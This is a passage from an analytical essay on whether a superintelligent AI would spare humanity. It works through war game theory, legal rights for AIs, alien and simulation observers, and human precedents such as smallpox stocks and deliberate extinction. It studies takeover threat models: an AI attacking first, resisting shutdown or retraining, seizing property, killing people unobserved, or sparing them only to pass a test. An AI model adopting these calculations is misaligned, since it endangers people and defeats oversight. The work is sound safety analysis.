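The third problem is especially serious with an AI that improves quickly. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, and the AI's chance of winning is 50% this year but will be 95% from next year on. The AI could then expect 76% of the original resources from a war next year, so it would accept no less, and people could hope for at most 24% a year. If people attack now, they can expect 40% a year, which adds up to 200% of a year's resources over five years. If they keep the peace, they get at most 196%, even if the AI gives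 them everything in the first year. The AI might promise to be more generous later, but nobody could make it keep the promise. People therefore have a reason to strike first, despite the losses from war.

An AI that expects this has a reason to strike even earlier. *Meet the Players* calls such a situation a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. It recommends cooperation that leaves each side at least as well off as before, by that side's own standards. This could work even between minds with very different values, because neither has to understand what the other wants if it can see what the other accepts. But part of the case for such cooperation is that people who stand to lose will fight back, and an AI that could easily defeat them would have less reason to ask for their consent.

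The agent might also offer very poor terms. A commenter on *Meet the Players* describes a game in which one player proposes how to divide ten tokens and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. One token is better than none, but a player who always accepts one token can expect never to be offered more.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose a change in the law to keep humans and AIs out of such a war. Companies currently own their AIs and may shut them down or retrain them. An AI whose goals differ from its company's therefore has a reason to resist, and threats of legal punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. In their model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does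 better by attacking, regardless of what the other does.

Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract not to start a war couldn't be relied on, because the war might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one to trade computing power for a new vaccine. If each side gains 3 from every trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

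This calculation doesn't include discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed, but it can also limit their total value. With a discount factor of 0.999, an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000. Trade beats an attack only if the discount factor is above 0.9994, which means the parties can discount the future by up to about 20% a year if they trade every day, but only 0.06% if they trade once a year.

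The model also limits the winner of a war to a payoff of 5,000, however long it keeps the loser's resources. If those resources yielded more than 3 for each exchange the winner had given up, attacking would be the better choice at any discount factor. Salib and Goldstein would reply that the winner loses the gains from trade, but comparative advantage doesn't establish whether those gains exceed what the captured resources would yield.

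Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other. Suppose the whole future of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI. If it trades and humans attack, it gets nothing, so trading is better only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely not to attack. If trade is worth 20,000, a 6% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous. At that stage people could still force AIs to work for nothing, so paying them would be a convincing sign of good intentions.

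Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes human conflict less likely. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This evidence comes from people who could not easily wipe out their trading partners and then do the partners' work better themselves. They also mention a case in which trade failed to protect people. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, even though this damaged the country's commerce. The Inquisition kept the proceeds, while others bore much of the loss. A group of AIs could do the same if some of them gained from seizing human property and others lost from the end of trade.

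Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. They also concede that a weaker AI could use its earnings to become that powerful, in which case rights would have delayed the conflict and made it worse. They would therefore deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would punish attempts to gain too much power. These rules would have to hold while the AI was still weak enough to fear the penalties. Since AI companies are trying to make their systems as capable as possible, an AI that could easily defeat humanity and had nothing to gain from trade doesn't seem far-fetched.

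### Sharing a law with stronger neighbours

Some writers hope that AIs will respect human property even after human work has lost its value. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares people in that situation to someone choosing a country to retire to. He argues that retirees have few skills to offer, so it matters most to them that the locals obey the law and respect property. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, he thinks people could live well for a long time in a world they hardly understand.

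Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why AIs might keep to such a law. An AI that takes part in a property system has a reason not to undermine it, because if AIs took from humans, the other AIs might then take from it. Assadi compares this to the experience of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute members of his own congregation. In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Assadi distinguishes his proposal from Salib and Goldstein's, which relies on AIs still wanting to employ people.

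Assadi's argument therefore avoids the weaknesses of comparative advantage, but it requires AIs to believe that taking from humans would put the AIs' own property at risk. People have protected property among themselves for thousands of years while taking land from wild animals, and few landowners have worried that their own land would be taken next. Everyone can rely on the clear line between humans and other animals, and AIs might rely on an equally clear line between themselves and humans.

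They would find it harder to draw such a line if AIs and humans owned shares in the same companies, or if there were many kinds of AI with very different abilities. Older AIs might object to a rule that let the strong take from the weak, since newer AIs would soon be stronger than them. Their objection would protect others only if the strongest AIs still needed the older ones' cooperation.

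## Possible observers and other civilisations

An agent that needs nobody on Earth might still have reason to spare humanity, because aliens, other AIs, or whoever runs the simulation it lives in might punish it for destroying humanity or refuse to deal with it afterwards. In the earlier inequality, S stands for the penalties from such third parties that the agent avoids by sparing others. Nobody has detected an observer of this kind, and much of the thinking about how one might behave comes from attempts to explain why nobody has.

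### Aliens who keep their distance

The galaxy contains hundreds of billions of stars, and its potentially habitable planets are on average much older than the Earth. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could get from the galaxy's centre to its edge in about five million years, which is short compared with the ages of these planets. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, a puzzle now known as the Fermi paradox.

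Perhaps aliens know about the Earth and have chosen to leave it alone. Olaf Stapledon described such a policy in his novel *Star Maker* (1937). His Symbionts hide from less developed worlds "lest they should lose their independence of mind". They make contact only when a world has become a utopia and begun to travel in space, and then they treat it as an equal. Their concern for the independence of these worlds goes beyond a wish to learn from them.

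In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. IFLScience quotes his view that deliberate avoidance is the only way to understand the lack of contact. Ball also considered whether the Earth might be a laboratory and humanity the subject of experiments, an idea he called morbid and grotesque. But aliens who were only curious might well prefer a laboratory to a zoo, since experiments can show causes that watching can't.

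Martyn Fogg's 1987 interdict hypothesis gives the aliens a motive closer to valuing knowledge and variety. Lane (2025) reports in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* that Fogg quoted an earlier writer's suggestion that advanced species might treat information as "the universal criterion of value". Their probes would then study the Earth without disturbing it. Lane adds that if people learned about the probes, human culture might come to reflect the observers' knowledge and values, and the observers would have less to learn from the Earth.

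Valuing knowledge and variety could explain why aliens keep some planets as reserves, but it is much harder to see why they would keep most of them. They would learn less from the thousandth reserve than from the tenth, but the material in both would be equally useful for other purposes. Any group that settled the planets it had finished studying would also soon have more resources than groups that left theirs alone.

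### Studying a possible rival

Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information*, an earlier paper on PhilArchive, derives two conflicting motives from instrumental convergence. Lane argues that aliens will want to survive and acquire resources, whatever their ultimate goals. An advanced civilisation can make most goods at home more easily than it can ship them between stars. Information is easy to send, so it is the resource most worth collecting from elsewhere. Inhabited planets have the most of it, but they are also where dangerous rivals arise. Lane calls this the dual-goals hypothesis.

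Lane thinks that even very advanced visitors could learn something here. George de Mestral invented Velcro after burdock seeds stuck to his socks and coat, and on a planet without hooked seeds perhaps nobody would think of it. Visitors could also use human history to improve their predictions about other civilisations, as Tyler expects superintelligences to do. Lane doesn't expect them to finish their studies quickly. Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees for 60 years, and he suggests that two thousand years of studying a planet might seem brief to such a civilisation.

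Lane imagines two groups running the search. The Defenders care mostly about survival, while the Explorers mainly want to learn. Both would want to work in secret, because people who discovered the visitors might withhold information, copy their technology or reveal where they came from. They would send small probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. If the civilisation launches 50 probes and each builds ten more, three rounds of copying produce 50,000. Lane reckons this is enough to cover the galaxy's disc, with each probe watching the space within 100 light years of it.

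The wish to survive overrides the wish to learn once the danger from a planet exceeds the value of its information. A probe stationed nearby would judge when this had happened and remove the threat, which might mean killing everyone. Lane believes humanity isn't dangerous to any alien civilisation at present. He thinks superintelligent AI may be the technology aliens would find most threatening.

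One can write his condition for sparing a planet for another year as

**value of the year's information > chance of disaster from waiting × value of everything the disaster would destroy**

Suppose the aliens expect to survive for another billion years, and each of those years is worth a thousand times as much to them as a year of studying the Earth. A disaster would then destroy a trillion times the value of a year's study, so they should wait a year to study us only if the chance that waiting leads to disaster is below one in a trillion.

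Lane answers that the aliens could safely wait as long as they were sure they could destroy the planet quickly. But he also argues that nobody, however advanced, can predict which technologies are still to come. It is hard to see how aliens who accepted this could be sure of that when the society they were watching was inventing new things every week. They might do better to cripple its technology early and go on studying its art and wildlife, although the society would then no longer be undisturbed.

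The hypothesis also has the gap that Thorstad found in other arguments from convergence. Survival and information may be useful for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that every civilisation would kill to survive or cross the galaxy to gather information. Lane points out that his hypothesis fits humanity's continued existence, but so does the simpler explanation that nobody is nearby. In his 2025 paper, he uses the hypothesis to argue that scientists should take seriously the possibility that aliens are active on Earth now, but the presence of aliens would need evidence of its own.

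### A rule that everyone has to keep

The zoo hypothesis explains the silence only if no civilisation breaks the rule against contact, since a single message or spacecraft would end the Earth's isolation. If each civilisation complies with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all comply with probability 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of civilisations. For 100 civilisations this is about 37%, and for 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. Lane cites an estimate that at least 2.8 million planets in the galaxy could have produced a technological civilisation if life develops readily. For there to be an even chance that so many civilisations all comply, each would need less than about a one in four million chance of breaking the rule.

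They would also have to keep following the rule against contact. If there were only 100 civilisations and each broke the rule once in ten million years, one of them would make contact about every 100,000 years. A civilisation may also contain dissidents, and a small group of them with a transmitter could break the rule.

The calculation is too pessimistic if civilisations influence one another. If all the others copied one leader, the chance that everyone complied would be the chance that the leader did. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) examines how the first successful civilisation could have influenced all those that came later. That civilisation might have had the galaxy to itself for a very long time, and so could have taught each newcomer the rule.

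The astronomer Duncan Forgan objected that distance matters as well as time, first in *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) and then with the simulations in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016). Suppose two civilisations arise on opposite sides of the galaxy, 65,000 light years apart. If the younger one starts listening 50,000 years after the older one starts transmitting, no signal has reached it yet, and it forms its own customs. If the gap is 80,000 years, it can hear the older one from the beginning.

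Forgan scattered civilisations at random over a ring of the galaxy between about 20,000 and 33,000 light years from its centre. He gave each one a random starting date and lifetime. Two civilisations could belong to the same group if

**(speed of light × difference in starting dates)² − (distance between them)² > 0**

Forgan grouped two civilisations together if light from the older one could reach the younger one's location before it began, and if they existed for long enough to communicate. The earliest civilisation led the first group, and the earliest one outside that group led the next, until every civilisation had a place. Forgan repeated the process 30 times for each combination of settings.

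When civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average and their starting dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each civilisation formed its own group unless the galaxy contained more than 300 of them. When the standard deviation was only one million years, the number of groups fell to about three in a galaxy with more than 1,000 civilisations. With 500 civilisations, a single group required an average lifetime above roughly 250,000 years. One very old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. Forgan's overall conclusion is stricter than these figures suggest. He thinks one "Galactic Club" could form only if all civilisations lasted much longer than a million years and arose close together in time, and he sees no obvious reason why they should.

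The model covers only the customs that civilisations start with. Forgan allows that separate groups might later meet and agree on a common rule, or that a powerful group might impose one on the others. The Earth might also lie in a region controlled by a group that avoids contact. His results therefore weaken the zoo hypothesis but don't refute it.

Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch reconsidered the zoo hypothesis in a 2024 *Nature Astronomy* paper, described and quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024). They argue that the other explanations for the silence are even worse, leaving a choice between a zoo and a galaxy with no other technological civilisations. They admit that the zoo's rules might have had to last for billions of years, and note that Stapledon had expected different races to want different policies for the galaxy.

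Crawford and Schulze-Makuch discuss two ways to make the rule easier to keep. The first civilisation might have imposed it on all the others, as Hair proposed. Or the aliens might care only about technological societies, as Amri Wandel has suggested, in which case they would have had to hide for only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. Hiding would still be hard, because machines give off waste heat and spacecraft leave debris that could drift into the solar system. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think humanity might be able to test the hypothesis within about half a century by ruling out the remaining ways to hide.

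Lane's later paper cites theirs and offers another solution to the problem. In his account, one civilisation dominates each region, so no agreement is necessary. That civilisation conceals itself and has destroyed its rivals or frightened them into hiding. This explains the silence without requiring every civilisation to show restraint, but it assumes that the strongest one shows no restraint towards anyone it considers dangerous.

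Protecting humanity would take much less agreement than keeping the galaxy silent. An agent that wanted to take the Earth could have reason to hold back if one observer cared about the planet, was strong enough to punish the agent, and was near enough to notice in time. Such an observer could exist even if a galaxy-wide rule failed. But ignoring the observer would be dangerous only if it existed, and the silence is no evidence that it does.

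### Striking first in a dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* gives a bleaker explanation for the silence. It compares every civilisation to an armed hunter moving quietly through a forest, who can only "open fire and eliminate them" when he finds others. Lane sets out three premises behind this. First, a civilisation can't tell whether a distant one is peaceful, or whether the distant one considers it peaceful. Second, a harmless society can become dangerous within a few centuries, which may be less time than a message takes to travel between them. Third, whoever attacks first may win outright, since the victim may never learn where the attack came from.

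Lane argues that repeated dealings can't build trust between aliens who don't understand each other's actions, because a single misunderstanding can start an endless series of reprisals. Every message also risks revealing the sender's position. He sees little to gain from trade either, since each side can make its own goods and collect information secretly. Unlike the zoo hypothesis, the dark forest hypothesis requires no agreement between civilisations. If even one civilisation hunts, the others have to hide or risk destruction, whatever they would have preferred.

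Lane quotes the US Vice President Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. But an attack carries risks too. A stronger hunter may see it and trace it back. An attack therefore makes sense only if

**q × L > r × L + v + k**

Here q is the chance that the others will destroy the attacker if it spares them, and r is the chance that attacking leads to its own destruction. L is the value of the attacker's whole future, v is the value of what it could still learn from the others, and k is the value of the resources the attack would use. If L is enormous, v and k hardly matter, and the attacker mainly has to compare q with r. A civilisation that sees a 1% chance of danger from its neighbours and a 2% chance that an attack would expose it should not attack.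 If it followed Cheney's rule, it would have to treat both dangers as certain, so it couldn't use the rule to decide whether to attack.

Lane accepts part of this. He expects the strategy to appeal most to a civilisation that believes it is among the first, and thinks that later ones might hide instead of attacking. A possible third party can therefore restrain an agent even if it has no interest in the victims. But this protects the victims only from attacks that could be noticed from far away, and a superintelligence on Earth could kill everyone with a virus without anyone far away noticing. Fear of hunters might even give it a reason to kill people, since their broadcasts into space could reveal its position.

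The argument does not easily explain why humans are still alive. As Lane points out, a civilisation that cared only about survival could have sent probes to destroy life-bearing planets long before any technology appeared there, and we have never hidden. The civilisation would also have had a reason to make its probes settle the planets they visited, since this would have given them more resources for finding and destroying others. Lane replies that discovering one colony could expose all the others, and that distant colonies might turn on each other.

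### Telling a superintelligence that it may be watched

The open letter by Miller and his co-authors, which also makes the option-value argument, relies heavily on third parties, as does Turchin's earlier message. The letter suggests, for instance, that a superintelligence ready to kill everyone might be in a simulation. If humans succeed in building a safe AI, their descendants may simulate the present period many times, to learn how likely success was or as a game. If there were 999 simulated AIs for every real one and an AI could not tell which it was, it should put the chance that it was real at one in a thousand. The people running the simulation might be testing whether it was trustworthy, or they might switch it off once there were no humans left to watch.

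The letter also describes possible observers in the same world as the AI. An AI loyal to humans may be in hiding. Aliens may be watching the Earth, and the fact that they haven't destroyed life here suggests they don't object to it. They may be related to us, if life spread to several planets from a common source. The letter adds that other AIs might not trust one that had seized human property.

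Such a threat gives an agent a sufficient reason for restraint if

**probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from destroying others**

A very small chance of punishment can give an AI reason to spare people. Suppose killing them would gain it a billionth of everything it hoped for, which is more than Greenblatt's estimate, and the penalty would be losing everything. A chance of punishment just above one in a billion would then outweigh the gain. An agent confined to the solar system would need a much more probable threat to leave the whole Earth alone. By Turchin's figures, it would give up about half of the easily available solid matter, so the chance of losing everything would have to be above 50%.

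### Observers who want the opposite

If a one in a billion chance of punishment counts, then so does every other possibility that is equally likely. Some observers might punish the agent for sparing people, or reward it for killing them. The condition then becomes

**(chance of punishment for destroying − chance of punishment for sparing) × penalty > gain from destroying others**

This assumes that the two punishments are equally severe. Suppose the chance of meeting observers who would punish the agent for destroying humanity is three in a billion, and the chance of meeting observers who would punish it for sparing humanity is two and a half in a billion. The difference is half a billionth, so an agent that would gain a billionth of everything by destroying humanity should still go ahead. An appeal like the letter's therefore has to show that observers who want people alive are more likely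 than the others by enough to outweigh the agent's gain.

| Possible observer | What it might want from an AI on Earth |
|---|---|
| Descendants of humans who test simulated AIs | Kindness to people |
| Aliens who keep the Earth as a reserve | An undisturbed planet |
| Aliens who remove possible rivals | No superintelligence at all, whether it is kind or not |
| Hunters in a dark forest | Neither the AI nor humans |
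| An AI that destroyed its own makers and simulates the past | A repeat of its own history |

The case for a favourable balance is strongest for simulations. People who survived the arrival of superintelligence would have reason to test AIs for kindness to humans, and it is harder to think of anyone who would test them for cruelty. A simulated AI also gains nothing real by destroying simulated people. If an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in such a test, and killing real people would bring it a billionth of everything it could hope for, then sparing people is the better choice as long as the reward for passing is more than nine billionths.

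But the reward has to be something the agent wants. Miller and his co-authors promise to treat a well-behaved AI kindly, which would not motivate an AI that only wants paperclips. The testers would have to offer to make real paperclips for it, and it would have to believe them. One reader of the letter worried that telling an AI it might be in a simulation could make deception more likely. An AI that spared people only to pass a test would have no reason to keep sparing them once it was confident the test was over.

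Reputation among other AIs is a weaker reason to spare humans. The commenter who answered the letter as a squiggle maximiser asked why other unfriendly AIs would trust it less for killing humans. As with Assadi's argument about property, those AIs would have reason to worry only if they expected the same treatment.

The letter suggests that naturally evolved aliens might see humans' survival as a good sign, and that humans could serve as the AI's ambassadors to them. It adds that aliens who had picked up earlier signals from Earth might be able to tell if the AI had killed the original humans and recreated them. But the first radio broadcasts have travelled only a little over a hundred light years, so aliens farther away would have to rely on what the AI told them. Another commenter on the letter thought that any agent with a reason to take over the whole universe would look like a permanent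 enemy to everyone else. If that is what alarms aliens, an AI could reassure them better by limiting its expansion than by keeping the original humans alive.

The AI might also build agents that later judge it. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would have imperfect control over the distant agents it built, and their goals might drift from its own. Miller and his co-authors propose that by sparing the humans who made it, the AI could help establish a rule that agents do not eliminate their makers. However, its creations would need a reason to follow that rule. An agent strong enough to destroy its maker would presumably consider what it could gain and who might punish it, and its maker's past kindness to someone else would affect neither.

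The letter even extends its argument to humans in other branches of the multiverse, parallel versions of history that exist on some interpretations of quantum physics. These humans might do something the AI wants in their branch if it spares people in this one. The two sides couldn't communicate, so each would have to predict what the other would do and act on that, an arrangement philosophers call acausal trade. People elsewhere would have to imagine this particular kind of AI, predict its choice correctly and be willing to reward that choice. AIs in other branches might instead reward this AI for not sparing people.

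The agent would also need to show only as much restraint as an observer could check. It could keep a small reserve of the original people as ambassadors to show any alien who asked, and use the rest of the planet for itself.

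## How people and AI systems that seek knowledge have treated other beings

People have often decided whether to spare species much weaker than themselves, though nobody has yet observed a superintelligence making such a decision. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* cites the human record, including the sterilisation of Mars probes, as evidence that agents protect complexity more as they gain power. Microbes and parasites are a good test of how far the desire for knowledge alone leads people to spare other species, because hardly anyone feels sorry for them.

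### Possible life on Mars and the icy moons

COSPAR (2026), the international Committee on Space Research, maintains the guidelines that space agencies use to avoid carrying Earth microbes to other worlds. The guidelines have two objectives. Research into the origin and evolution of life, and into the chemistry behind it, "must not be compromised", and the Earth must be safe from anything a returning spacecraft brings back. Neither objective concerns the good of alien life. If there are microbes on Mars, the policy protects them because Earth microbes could compromise research by displacing them or confusing the search for them.

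How much protection a world gets depends on how interesting it is. COSPAR considers Jupiter's moon Io of no direct interest for understanding how life began, so it asks for no control of microbes on missions there. Its limits for more interesting places are much stricter.

| Mission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mars orbiter or flyby | At most a 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years and 5% in the next 30, unless the spacecraft is as clean as a lander |
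| Mars lander that isn't looking for living organisms | At most 500,000 bacterial spores in total, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces |
| Mars lander that looks for living organisms, or enters a region where Earth microbes might grow | At most 30 spores on its surfaces, or on the parts that touch the samples or the region |
| Orbiter or lander at an icy world | Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a living Earth organism reaches a place warm enough for it to multiply |

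"Warm enough" means above −28°C, because no known organism from Earth can multiply at lower temperatures. The limits restrict the risk of contamination but don't eliminate it. If 100 missions to Jupiter's moon Europa each carried the maximum risk allowed, the combined chance of contaminating it would be about 1%.

The policy also has a time limit, the "period of biological exploration", during which agencies try to preserve a world's native state for a first biological study. For icy worlds it lasts 1,000 years from the start of this century. For Mars it lasts 50 years from a spacecraft's launch, so every new mission extends it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (National Academies, 2006) quotes a 1967 NASA rule against carrying Earth life to a planet "until it is determined that life does or does not exist" there and scientists have explored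 the character of any life. Under that wording, even an inhabited planet would lose its protection once scientists had studied its life, much as Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest in humans.

Protecting the Earth also comes before the interests of science. COSPAR makes it the highest priority in Mars exploration. If scientists found something from Mars that could reproduce, they would have to keep the sample sealed unless they sterilised it.

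In one respect, this restraint has grown with power. Earlier versions of the policy singled out Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, while the 2026 version puts every large, round, icy body under the stricter rules unless a mission's planners can show that the risk is remote. The policy changed because of new evidence that more of these worlds might be habitable. But the power to send people to Mars will make restraint harder. *Planetary protection knowledge gap closure enabling crewed missions to Mars* (Spry, Race and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from robots to human explorers, who will be much harder to keep clean. COSPAR says that its goals should not be relaxed for them, but concedes that a crew on the surface can't do everything inside closed systems.

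Planetary protection is the best example of people taking trouble to protect other beings mainly for the sake of knowledge, and they do it without knowing whether those beings exist. The burden is small, though, because the rules regulate exploration of Mars rather than forbid it. States also have a legal reason to follow COSPAR's policy, which is voluntary but helps them comply with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds.

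### The smallpox virus in two laboratories

Vaccination eradicated smallpox in nature, and nobody has caught the disease since 1978. Two maximum-security laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, still keep live samples of the variola virus that causes it (Meyer, Ehmann and Smith, 2020, *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*). Under an agreement arranged through the World Health Organization, both laboratories were supposed to destroy their samples on 31 December 1993, but they kept them. Destroying the samples would have been the first deliberate destruction of a human disease together with the organism that causes it (Watanabe, *Poxvirus Research Advances May Stay Stock Destruction*).

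The virologist Bernard Fields defended keeping the smallpox virus for the sake of knowledge alone. Destroying it, he said, "ends the whole issue of possibly understanding it in the future". This applies the option-value argument to one of the viruses most harmful to people. Robbins, in *Smallpox Stores*, replied that the only moral reason to study a virulent microbe is to learn the minimum needed to eradicate it. Kreeger, in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, reports that a ten-member WHO committee unanimously agreed that the danger of an accidental outbreak or a biological attack outweighed the research value of keeping the virus, especially as scientists had alternatives to the live virus.

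Later critics gave more reasons to destroy the smallpox virus. Hammond (2007), in *Should the US and Russia destroy their stocks of smallpox virus?*, argued that destroying the stocks would greatly reduce the chance that smallpox would kill again. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* maintains that researchers have largely completed the WHO-approved programme, and that the two governments lose the moral high ground by keeping the virus. It adds that if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was caused deliberately.

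In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus that had been stored for more than 60 years. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* cites this discovery, along with the laboratory synthesis of the related horsepox virus, to argue that destroying the official smallpox stocks would now be pointless. Synthesis weakens the arguments both for keeping the stocks and for destroying them. If scientists can rebuild the virus from its genome, destroying the samples loses less knowledge but also removes less of the danger.

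For decades the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, called for the smallpox virus to be destroyed but let the laboratories holding it keep it temporarily for essential research. In 2024 the Assembly became more favourable to keeping the virus. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, it endorsed the committee's consensus advice that the laboratories should keep the virus for research on smallpox and mpox, a related disease. The Assembly plans to review the question in 2029, or sooner if needed.

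Scientists' opinions on whether to preserve the smallpox virus seem to depend partly on their work. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* reports a questionnaire in which 60.6% of participants wanted to preserve it. The figure was 68% among researchers in basic science, while clinicians were evenly divided. The participants may not be typical of their professions, but one would expect this pattern if people who study viruses give more weight to knowledge.

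Keeping the virus secure also depends on outside supervision. The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Senator Kaine's office (2026) warned in a letter that leaving would increase the risk of accidents and theft, since WHO sets both laboratories' safety standards and governs their inspection. Inspectors still visited the American laboratory that spring, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction.

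People here have spared a collection of frozen samples, mostly because research on it might protect humans. An AI that treated humanity the same way might keep a few frozen embryos in two guarded vaults and reconsider every few years whether to destroy them.

### Collectors and the great auk

Some people who valued a species for its rarity have helped to destroy it. Hunters killed the great auk, a large flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, for food and feathers until few were left. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues, 2006) describes how ornithologists and museum administrators then joined other collectors in seeking skins and eggs before the bird disappeared, and how their demand hastened its extinction. Hunters killed the last known breeding pair on an island off Iceland in 1844, and although museums got their specimens, nobody can now study a living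 great auk.

Standard economics predicts that hunting alone will rarely exterminate a species, because the last animals are too expensive to find. Courchamp and colleagues start from a model in which hunters increase their effort as long as

**price of an animal > c ÷ (q × x)**

Here c is the cost of a day's hunting, x is the number of animals left, and q is the share of them that a hunter catches in a day. The right-hand side is the cost of catching one animal, which rises without limit as x approaches zero. If the price stays the same, hunting eventually loses money and the survivors can recover.

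Courchamp and colleagues then let the price rise as the species becomes rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day's hunting costs $100 and catches one in every thousand of the remaining birds. Ordinary buyers pay $200 for a bird, and demand from collectors adds $8 million divided by the square of the number of birds left.

| Birds left | Cost of catching one | Price without collectors | Price with collectors |
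|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $200 | $208 |
| 400 | $250 | $200 | $250 |
| 200 | $500 | $200 | $400 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 50 | $2,000 | $200 | $3,400 |

Collectors lower the colony size at which hunting stops being profitable from 500 birds to 400, which is still a healthy colony. But if a storm or disease reduces the colony to fewer than 100, hunting becomes profitable again. Each bird killed then makes the next one more valuable, so hunters have a reason to continue until none are left.

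Courchamp and colleagues found that rarer species fetched higher prices in several markets. Villagers in Papua New Guinea charged collectors more for rarer butterflies, even after an adjustment for wingspan. Among 57 kinds of wild sheep, goats and their relatives, hunters paid more to shoot the rarer ones, and some paid over $400,000 for a rare wild sheep. Courchamp and colleagues add that sophisticated firearms have shifted trophy hunters' interest from dangerous animals to rare ones.

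Scientific knowledge of a species can also attract buyers. When biologists described a turtle from the Indonesian island of Roti, collectors learned that it was rare, and prices in importing countries rose as high as $2,000. Hunters then took so many that the turtle nearly disappeared from the wild. Legal protection can also alert buyers to a species' rarity. Over 30 years, 133 species moved to the strictest list of the international treaty on wildlife trade. Illegal trade had been reported for 89 of them, and for 23 of those 89 it peaked around the time of the move.

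This evidence is suggestive at best. Courchamp and colleagues warn that correlation doesn't prove causation, and call the great auk only a possible example. In later work, Angulo and Courchamp acknowledge that the whole theory had relied on the undemonstrated assumption that people value rarity.

The model also assumes that anyone may hunt. A collector who leaves a bird alone will probably lose it to another collector, whereas a single owner of all the birds could breed them and sell a few each year. A superintelligence without rivals could wait, like the owner, but several competing AIs that each wanted samples of humanity might behave more like the museums.

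### Exterminating a species on purpose

Gene editing may soon let people exterminate some species with little harm to others. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines when this could be justified. The group of nineteen, which includes ethicists, ecologists and conservation biologists, discussed three cases at a workshop in 2024.

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals and birds, sometimes including people. Governments have removed it from North America by releasing huge numbers of flies sterilised with radiation, so that wild females that mate with them produce no young. Doing the same across South America would probably cost too much. Scientists have now engineered a strain whose female larvae survive only if they receive an antibiotic. Breeders can use this strain to raise only males, or they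 can release fertile males whose daughters will die. Scientists might eventually add a gene drive, which passes a trait to nearly all offspring and could spread it through the whole species.

Most of the group find the case for exterminating the screwworm compelling. The screwworm causes terrible suffering, and removing it from North and Central America is not known to have done substantial environmental harm.

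The argument from harm is even stronger for the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year. But people can eliminate the malaria parasite without exterminating the mosquitoes, for example with vaccines, bed nets and genetic changes that stop mosquitoes from carrying it. Kaebnick and colleagues therefore see no need to exterminate the mosquitoes, and think exterminating the parasite would be easier to justify.

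The third case concerns rats and mice that threaten rare birds on islands. A gene drive could remove them more humanely than poison, but the group opposes using one if there is more than a negligible risk that it would spread and wipe out the species worldwide. These rodents get more protection than the screwworm, even though people regard rats and mice as pests.

The cases suggest that driving a species to extinction is acceptable only when it does very great harm, no milder remedy will work, and other species face little risk. Kaebnick and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare. They also want the people most affected to have a leading say, although the loss of a species may concern everyone. One of them, the philosopher Clare Palmer, told Texas A&M (2025) that the benefits must be balanced against "the moral responsibilities we have towards all species".

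The reasons for restraint in these cases are moral and ecological. Kaebnick and colleagues' case for keeping the screwworm lists whatever value it has in itself and its possible role in nature, but not what scientists might learn from it. This is perhaps partly because their definition of full extinction allows captive colonies to survive, so someone who wanted only to study screwworms could agree to exterminate them everywhere else.

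The group also suspects that dislike of parasites affects people's judgement. While trying to save endangered animals, conservationists have killed off lice that live only on those animals, such as the California condor louse. If variety were all they valued, they would have tried to save both the animals and the lice.

The screwworm is evidence against the claim that restraint grows with power. In most of South America, the fly has survived until now because eradicating it is too expensive. As better technology lowers the cost, only the moral and ecological arguments for sparing it will remain, and most of the group think these are too weak to save it.

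### Language models that can share or kill

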